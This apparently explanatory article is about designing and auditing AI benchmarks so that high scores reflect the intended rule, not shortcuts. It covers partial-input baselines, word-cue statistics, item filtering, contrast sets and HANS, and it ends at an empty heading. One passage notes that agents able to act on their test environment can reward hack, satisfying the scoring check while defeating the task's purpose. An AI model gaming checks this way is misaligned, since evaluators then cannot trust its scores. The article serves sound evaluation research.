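# Designing benchmarks that reward finding hidden structure rather than exploiting shortcuts

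## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test sets miss it

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing artificial intelligence systems. It has a set of items, usually questions or inputs with known answers, and a metric that turns a system's answers into a score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that researchers take the items and metric to represent some task or ability, and that a research community adopts them as a shared way to compare systems. GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, has grade-school word problems as its items and an exact match with the right answer as its metric. Its designers meant it to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

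Every test also needs a harness, the software around the model that manages prompts, memory, tools and outputs. The harness alone can change a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% require a specific output format, which can be hard for a model regardless of the question. A system that reasons correctly but puts its answer in the wrong field may lose the point.

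The intended rule, or hidden structure, of a benchmark task is the relation between input and answer that the designer has in mind. A high score should mean that a system has learned this rule. A shortcut is a different rule that scores well on the benchmark's items but fails in other cases where the intended rule still holds. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) try to bring together the literature's several other terms for much the same thing in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. One of these terms, "Clever Hans behaviour", comes from a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but relied on the questioner's face.

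In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the usual reference on shortcuts, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a toy problem in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could therefore separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. People use shape, but the network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

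A same-distribution (or "i.i.d.") test uses items drawn by the same process as the training data. In practice, a researcher shuffles one collection and holds part of it back. An out-of-distribution test draws its items by a different process, so correlations found in training may no longer hold. Holding back items at random catches a system that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help on new items. It doesn't catch a shortcut, which Geirhos and colleagues define as a rule that passes the same-distribution test but fails out of distribution.

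### A classifier that recognised the hospital

The best-known real case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back scans from the same two places, but 0.815 on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

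Much of the gap came from how the researchers had pooled the data. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks each scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate scores 0.861 on the pooled test. Another network could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of scans from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but most regions of a typical NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so painting out the token would probably not have helped.

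Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the ordinary test and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, those scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the cue raised the score that a developer would normally report, even though the network did worse at a new hospital.

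Geirhos and colleagues say the model predicted well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which seems too strong. Within a single hospital, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, the original network still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. In Indiana it did no worse than networks trained at only one site, though that comparison is imprecise because there were just 39 positive scans. The network probably learned some real signs of pneumonia but also relied a good deal on recognizing the hospital, which made 0.931 a bad estimate of how well it detected pneumonia.

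### What a test can separate

A score depends only on a system's answers to the test items, so two rules that give the same answer on every item get the same score, whatever the metric and however many items there are. Adding a million more pictures with the stars in the same corners would reduce sampling noise but would not show whether a system uses shape or position.

More often, two rules agree on most items and disagree on a few. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and some cue agrees with the right answer on 90% of them. A system that follows only the cue scores 90%. A second system uses the intended rule but gets 8% of items wrong regardless of the cue, so it scores 92%. The standard error on that two-point difference is about 1.3 points, so in roughly one of every sixteen new samples of 1,000 items, the first system would tie or beat the second. If the cue agreed with the right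 answer 95% of the time, the first system would score higher, 95% to 92%.

The table keeps the original systems the same but varies how often the cue agrees with the answer in the test. It also adds a third system, which follows the cue on a random half of the items and the intended rule, with its slips, on the rest.

| Items where the cue agrees | Cue only | Half and half | Intended rule, 8% slips |
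|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 51% | 92% |

The scores in the last column stay the same because the errors there are unrelated to the cue. The scores in the other columns fall. A score of 10% on yes-or-no questions is informative because a system that knew nothing would get about half of them right. The middle column shows why one shifted test is not enough. Its score of 51% in the bottom row looks like guessing, and only the other two rows show that the system has half learned the task.

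A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data reproduces its correlations, because the same process generated both. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on fake-news and sarcasm detection, points out that the usual 80/20 split into training and test data leaves the shortcut equally present in both parts.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) gives a real example of the middle row. The task presents a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions makes the reason support the claim. BERT, then a widely used language model, scored 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. But the wording of the assumptions gave clues to the answer. When only one of the two contained "not", for example, that one was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated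 and the answer switched, so that words like "not" appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

This works only if the system has not trained on the altered items. If it has, it can learn to reverse a cue that is wrong nine times in ten, making that cue as useful as one that is right nine times in ten. Even the balanced version still contained patterns that ran across claim and assumption together, and BERT used them to rise above chance again when Niven and Kao trained it on that data.

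### Equal scores, different rules

When several rules fit the training data, the evidence suggests that we can't rely on training to settle on the intended one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, and nobody could have predicted from the ordinary scores which copies would do better.

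D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in medical imaging, health records and other fields, sometimes after changing only the random seed that starts training. They call this underspecification and distinguish it from cases where the cue carries information that the intended rule lacks, as when the cue-follower above won 95 to 92. In those cases, a developer who wants the intended rule must accept a lower score on the ordinary test. Under underspecification, a system with the intended rule scores just as well, but the ordinary test gives the developer no reason to choose it.

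A more capable model does not solve this problem and may exploit the shortcut more efficiently. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular fake-news collection whose real articles all come from one newswire and whose fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. After he removed the obvious giveaways, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.981 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and a small pretrained language model scored 0.999. Neither did much better than guessing on LIAR, a separately built benchmark, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. Part of that drop may be because LIAR consists of short political claims rather than articles, but the 0.999 score gave no sign that performance would drop at all.

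The general-purpose models of 2026 often have no training set tied to the benchmark, so "same distribution" is less clearly defined for them, but they still have habits that can act as shortcuts. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses questions in which an unstated constraint should change the answer. If the constraint matters in every item, a model that always prefers the constraint-heavy option passes without noticing any constraint. Agents can also learn shortcuts in training. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers planted an irrelevant marker in the factual questions used to train an agent by reinforcement learning, and the agent later made many needless web searches on maths problems that contained the marker. The reverse experiment, with a coding marker planted in maths problems, had almost no such effect, so a planted correlation does not always produce a shortcut. Agents that can act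 on their test environment can also reward hack, which means satisfying the scoring check in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

### A shortcut to what?

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the system is supposed to recognise the bird, but if it is supposed to classify birds by where they live, the background is the relevant evidence and the bird's features are the distraction. A cue that remains reliable in deployment may be good evidence for the task.

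Medicine has harder cases. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink is real information if the tool is used after a doctor has looked, though the tool would then partly repeat the doctor's judgement. A tool that helps make the first judgement won't have the ink. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube that shows up on the X-ray. A network that detects tubes might do well in every hospital, and so pass a test on new hospitals, but still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. The test has to break whichever correlation the tool can't rely on in its claimed use.

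Planetary orbits illustrate the same point with data that has no defects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network that predicted unseen orbits almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). When they trained it further to output gravitational forces, its answers implied a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that networks given a long history of positions represent the shape of the ellipse, while networks given only the last two positions represent the force. The networks that fit ellipses forecast more accurately, so they are better for someone who wants forecasts. Fitting the ellipse is a shortcut only if someone presents the network's accuracy as evidence that it found the law of gravity.

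Psychologists test things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, so they ask whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. They call this construct validity. For a benchmark, it is the degree to which the score supports the claim about the ability. Shortcuts can undermine it, and so can unrepresentative items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. Of the benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined the ability they were testing, but close to half of those definitions were contested, and without an agreed definition it is hard to say which rules count as shortcuts.

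Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, distinguish faults inside a benchmark, such as test items duplicated in the training data, from a failure of its results to carry over to the wider task. Removing the duplicates does not ensure that the results will carry over, as Verma's corpus illustrates.

### The designer's choices

A designer starts by writing down the claim the benchmark is meant to support and the cues a system may and may not use. The designer then checks the draft items for forbidden cues, for instance by measuring how well a model does when it sees only part of each item. If the check finds any, the designer can change the items or the rule of the task so that the cue no longer predicts the right answer. When the cues are too many or too subtle to edit one by one, the designer can instead filter the items, keeping only those that a chosen model gets wrong.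 Another option is to leave the items alone and split them differently, so that a correlation present in training doesn't hold at test time. The designer can also build new tasks whose rule the system has to discover during the test.

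## Auditing a draft benchmark for shortcuts

Reading draft items one at a time rarely reveals a shortcut, because every item can be fine while the collection is unbalanced. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that learned this late. The team built a Chinese test of spatial reasoning by taking sentences from novels and essays, swapping words like "inside" for words like "outside", and asking annotators whether the result still made sense. It checked that the annotators agreed with each other, but it noticed that simple models scored as well as people only when it started using the benchmark.

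An audit before release could have caught this. From the cheapest check to the most expensive, it might go like this:

1. Score some trivial policies, such as always choosing option A or always choosing the longest option.
2. Hide an essential part of every item and see how well a model does with the rest.
3. Count how often each word, or other simple feature, goes with each answer.
4. Train a model on some of the test items, still with the essential part hidden, and score it on the others.
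5. Repair, remove or keep the items that these checks flag, then run the checks again.

### Trivial policies

Ukraine publishes the multiple-choice questions it uses to test candidates for its appeal courts. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, turned them into a benchmark of 11,990 items with four options each, so chance is 25%. Always answering A scores 28.9%, choosing the longest option 27.8%, and choosing the option with the most words 30.1%. None of these scores is alarming, but they help interpret model results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 29.2% with the question hidden and answered A 92% of the time, which suggests that its score above chance came from favoring A rather than from clues in the options' text.

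Benchmarks in other formats need different baseline policies. Some benchmarks give a model the record of a failed agent run and ask which step caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on some of them, always naming the last step is almost always right. Many failures have no single decisive step, and in those cases the official answer is usually the step where the agent gave up. For interactive games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, the equivalent baseline is random play.

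### Hiding part of the item

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item, too little to solve it properly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The auditor reduces every training and test item to one chosen part of the input, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. If the model scores well above what it would get by always giving the most common answer, the visible part contains cues to the answer.

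The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). On SNLI, the best-known dataset for the task, the classifier scored 67.0%, while always giving the most common label scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always giving the most common label scored about 35%.

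The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the items. They saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the false sentence they often added a word like "nobody" or "no", and for the possible one they often made up a purpose or a reason. The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

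At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test set, or on the development set for MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Labels | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
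|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 3 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 3 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Converted from another dataset | 2 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Converted from another dataset | 2 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Converted from another dataset | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| SciTail | Automatic, with human labels | 2 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic, with human labels | 3 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
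| ADD-1 | Automatic, with human labels | 2 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Automatic, with human labels | 3 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Automatic, with human labels | 3 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but automatically converted hypotheses can contain cues too. On SPR, the network did better without the premise than the best published system had done with it (80.6%). Hypotheses written by language models also contain cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the check on items from three such models, and classifiers again succeeded without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's items also did better on another model's items than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share some patterns.

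Most current benchmarks have no training set, so auditors usually prompt an existing model with part of each item removed. For multimodal benchmarks, which combine text with images or video, they remove the visual part. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models from different providers only the text, with eight attempts per item. The models answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge.

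The share of accuracy a model keeps without images includes lucky guesses. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models keep 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. But a model that scores 60% on two-option questions with the image and 50% without it also keeps 83%, even though 50% is the chance score. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance score from both accuracies before taking their ratio, which gives zero in this example. For one small model, the raw ratios on the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse were almost the same, 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction they were 0.27 and 0.66, so the image matters much more in BLINK.

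Repeating the test also helps separate luck from leakage. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times without images on 522 visual tasks. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. By contrast, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the answer options from his exam without the questions, shuffling their order eight times. The model answered 1,419 items correctly all eight times, whereas luck alone would produce about 0.2 such items.

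The options in that exam are complete statements about the law, so a model that knows the law can often pick out the one that sounds real. On LEXam, another law benchmark, the options only refer to items in the question ("i and iii"), and accuracy on the same check was at chance.

### Counting single words

The next check looks for individual features that predict the answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard statistical test:

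z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of items that contain a word, p is the share of those items with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. With two balanced labels, p₀ is 0.5. Suppose a word appears in 400 items and 240 of them have the label "yes". Then p is 0.6, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z is 0.1/0.025 = 4.

That is strong evidence if the word was chosen in advance, because chance would produce a z of 4 or more about three times in 100,000. But an auditor tests the whole vocabulary, and among 28,000 harmless words, about one would reach that level by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested that many words in SNLI and divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of about z = 4.96. The word in the example falls below this threshold, but would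 exceed it if it appeared in 620 items with the same 60% share.

So z depends on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the imbalance, and in a very large dataset even a trivial imbalance will look significant. It also doesn't measure how much the imbalance can raise a score. Guessing "yes" whenever the example word appears gets 240 items right instead of 200, which adds only 0.4 percentage points on a benchmark of 10,000 items. It makes sense to also report what Jin and colleagues call coverage (how many items contain the feature, here 400) and productivity (how often those items share their most common label, here 60%). Their tool also counts pairs of words, since a pair can predict the label when neither word does alone.

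Collecting more items in the same way won't fix the imbalance. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who throws away a fraction r of the items in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. As the writer produces more items, the share of the word's remaining items that have the other label approaches 1/(2 − r). Throwing away one in three of the "wrong" items would produce the 60% in the example.

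### Is every correlation a problem?

Gardner and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the answer, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. Under this definition, even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, but a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and works out the sentiment from the whole sentence.

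Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats two different kinds of correlation as one. Suppose a set of reviews by people who like pizza includes "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews in this set. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't, so only "amazing" is part of what makes the review positive. The pizza correlation is also much more likely to break on new data, because it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who routinely use "amazing" to complain.

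The z test can't tell these cases apart, and passing it doesn't show that a word is irrelevant. If exactly half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contained a negation, neither "not" nor "amazing" would predict the label on its own, though changing either one could reverse the label. Eisenstein points out that such perfect balance almost never happens, so nearly every word will be somewhat correlated with the label. Deciding which correlations matter takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that features the label partly depends on are the more common kind in language tasks.

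A designer who follows Gardner and colleagues will try to balance all the flagged words, for instance by adding negative reviews that contain "amazing". One who follows Eisenstein will fix only those that could be changed on their own without changing the right answer.

The choice depends on what the benchmark is supposed to show. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to sort film reviews. Eisenstein's shorter list seems enough for that purpose, but not for a claim that a system understands how sentences express sentiment. If nearly every test example containing "amazing" is labelled positive, a system that only counts positive words will pass, even though the word does affect the label.

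### Training on the test items

Prompting a model with the image hidden shows what it can already do without the image, but not what it could learn to do from similar items. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore recommend that designers train a model on a benchmark before releasing the benchmark.

The audit splits the questions at random into five groups and removes the images or videos. A language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the text and correct answers of four groups and then answers the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every question a score, s(x), from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it reflects how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The benchmark's score is the average over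 all questions. Subtracting the same model's score before training separates the patterns in the test set from the knowledge that the model already had. The audit took about 36 minutes on one GPU for 5,130 questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
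| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the layout of rooms in videos, and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, and the answers are predictable. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In the CV-Bench questions about whether books or another object is closer, the books are closer in 60 of 64 cases. VSI-Bench also has questions about the sizes of objects, and because dishwashers are all about 90 centimetres, a model can give their size without using the video.

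A blind test without training would have missed much of this. Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar, which consists of questions selected to require the image. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's questions and 5.4 on MMStar. The reverse was true of MMMU, where training added nothing but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably because it knew the subject matter.

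The danger is realistic because a developer can generate training questions from the same templates without using the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, did much the same for text, training a classifier that saw the answer options but never the question. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test items and tested on the other half. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark with four options per question, the classifier scored 39%. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the number up to ten. This lowered chance accuracy from 25% to 10%, but the classifier scored 41%.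 Without training, the same underlying model scored only 23% from the options alone.

A designer can also ask an AI system to look for shortcuts. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 recommends giving a coding agent the benchmark's data and code and asking how it would raise the score, and says this led one project to rethink its evaluation entirely.

### What a baseline's score means

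When a baseline does badly, we know only that this baseline found no shortcut. To demonstrate the problem, Feng and colleagues built a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair gives away the label but neither word does so alone. A model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, but one that sees both can use the code words to label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

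They found a milder version in real data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they added just the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that had seemed free of shortcuts. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. The correct label was contradiction, presumably because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

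Even if a classifier that sees only part of each item scores high, a model that sees the whole item may not use the same shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues thought that the leading systems of 2018 relied on it heavily. The best one got 93.4% of the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, and 72.7% of those it had got wrong. But 72.7% is still far above chance, and the second group may be harder for other reasons.

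Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models rely on cues in the hypothesis. They took items that a cue-based model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A system that used only the hypothesis would get most of these wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the normal test. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the model scored only 42% on items edited from neutral to entailment. It mostly used the premise but still seems to have relied on the cues to some extent.

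A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be using real ability. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning and found that they sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then answer it. For example, if the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, the question is probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore flags an item only if models solve it from the options alone and infer a question that doesn't match the real one. That rule seems reasonable for a test of general knowledge. It would be too lenient for a test of vision, because an item solved without the picture doesn't test vision, even if solving it takes skill.

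### Removing flagged items

The obvious response is to delete the items that a baseline can solve. Brown and colleagues score every question, remove the batch with the highest s(x), and rescore the rest, repeating until they reach a limit on removals or no score is above a threshold. They adapted this loop from AFLite, an earlier algorithm for filtering items against a model. Rescoring matters because deletion can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues noted that if we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is not "contradiction".

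Deleting questions at random would also change the scores a little, so Brown and colleagues compared each method with random removal. They measured how much better the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored with the video than without it. On the full VSI-Bench, the gap was 12.4 points. Removing 54% of the questions by the automatic method widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7, while random removal left it at about 12. Hand-written rules for each type of question widened it further, to 16.7, and the team released that version as VSI-Bench-Debiased. The model's score without video fell from 44.7 on the full benchmark to 32.0 on the debiased version, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

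The rules removed 86% of one type of direction question and 2% of another, so the new set no longer tests the same mix of skills. The team also did not rerun the audit on the new set. The choice of items depends a good deal on the auditing model. Two versions of the audit, which differed in how many questions they removed and how they ranked them, flagged 1,132 questions between them and agreed on only 68.

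Ovcharov's results are more discouraging. He deleted every exam item that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders without seeing the question. On the remaining 8,128 items, again without the question, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. Rewriting the wrong options instead lowered the blind score to 16.8%, which is no better, because a model can learn to avoid the option that looks right. Chandak and colleagues saw a similar result with GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on the original, but the trained classifier's score rose from 87% to 93%.

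Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the labels rather than deleting items. Ovcharov thinks it is safer to remove a cue from every item than to discard the items that contain it. He cites a study of 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims, in which researchers removed the wording that revealed the outcome and found that models could still predict the outcome almost as well as before.

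## Counterfactual test sets: changing the item or changing the rule

Deleting items that contain a cue often leaves other cues behind, as happened with the Ukrainian exam. A counterfactual test set keeps the cue but breaks its link with the answer. The designer changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. One option is to make a small edit to an item that reverses the right answer but keeps the length, the topic and most of the words the same. The designer can also leave the items alone and change the rule of the task, such as by asking a model to add in base 9 instead of base 10.

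### Writing a contrast set

A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical items, edited by people so that the right answer usually changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and presented such sets for ten language datasets. One item, from a dataset about the order of events, describes an astronaut whose career "followed a normal progression once she was picked". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. Every other word is the same in both versions, so a model that relies only on those words will get at least one version wrong.

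The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. List the abilities that the benchmark should test. For the order of events, these might include understanding tense and words like "before".
2. Draw items at random from the finished test set.
3. Edit each item in one or more small ways, each aimed at an ability on the list, and record which ability it was.
4. Write the edits without looking at any model's answers, so that they don't end up targeting one model's quirks.
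5. Ask people who didn't write the edits to answer both the original and the edited items.
6. Keep the edits out of the training data, and report how often a model gets a whole group right.

Gardner and colleagues want the designers to make the edits themselves before release, because crowd workers may not know exactly what the dataset should measure. Most edits took only one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Sentences for a grammar task took 15 minutes each because the annotators also had to mark up the new grammatical structure. The labels from step 3 show where a model is weak. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic and sorting over a paragraph, a leading model scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step, but 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events.

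### Scoring whole groups

The consistency score is the share of groups in which a system gets every item right. For example, each group might be a pair of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only a cue that the edit leaves unchanged | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Gets 90% right, with independent errors | 90% | 81% |

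The cue-follower gives the same answer to both questions, so it always gets exactly one right. The coin-flipper gets both right a quarter of the time, and the third system does so 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The cue-follower and the coin-flipper both average 50% accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, even though only the cue-follower has learned a shortcut.

Consistency also falls as groups get larger. The third system would score only 59% on groups of five (0.9 to the fifth power), so scores from benchmarks with different group sizes aren't comparable. It is better to compare each score with the one that independent errors would give. For pairs, that is roughly the accuracy on the originals times the accuracy on the edits. The table makes this comparison for the five datasets where Gardner and colleagues wrote one edit per item. The models were among the best of 2020, and the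 figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Both right | Both right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| MC-TACO (times and durations) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
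| English parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 |

Accuracy fell on the edited items in every case, but only the parser's consistency was far below what independent errors would give. The parser had to decide which word a prepositional phrase modifies, such as "ate" in "we ate spaghetti with forks" or "spaghetti" in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs". It got exactly one of the two versions right in about 76% of pairs. It seems to have based its choice on the words before the phrase and mostly ignored the phrase. The same parser scored 95.7% on the field's standard test, where such cases are too rare for anyone to have noticed the problem.

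A high consistency score is weaker evidence than a low one, because the editors make only a few of the possible changes to each item and a model may fail on the ones they didn't think of.

### HANS, a test for named shortcuts

Contrast sets don't require a theory of which shortcut a model uses. A challenge set starts from such a theory. The best-known example is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built for natural language inference. They suspected that models were using three shortcuts, all of which lead to the answer "entailment":

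- The premise entails anything made up of its own words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- The premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

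The MultiNLI training data gave reason to suspect that models relied on the word-overlap rule. The rule gave the right answer for 2,158 items and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could learn to treat them as exceptions by using a second shortcut based on negation.

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 items from each template, for 30,000 in all. Four models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" almost every time. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on items where that was right and mostly below 10% where it was wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set but 0% on HANS items that swapped subject and object. The 100 copies of BERT later differed widely on these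 same items.

The items were also harder for crowd workers, who averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. Linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' errors were nearly all in one direction.

HANS is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful when a designer already suspects a particular shortcut. It can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has identified.

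### Paired edits on current models

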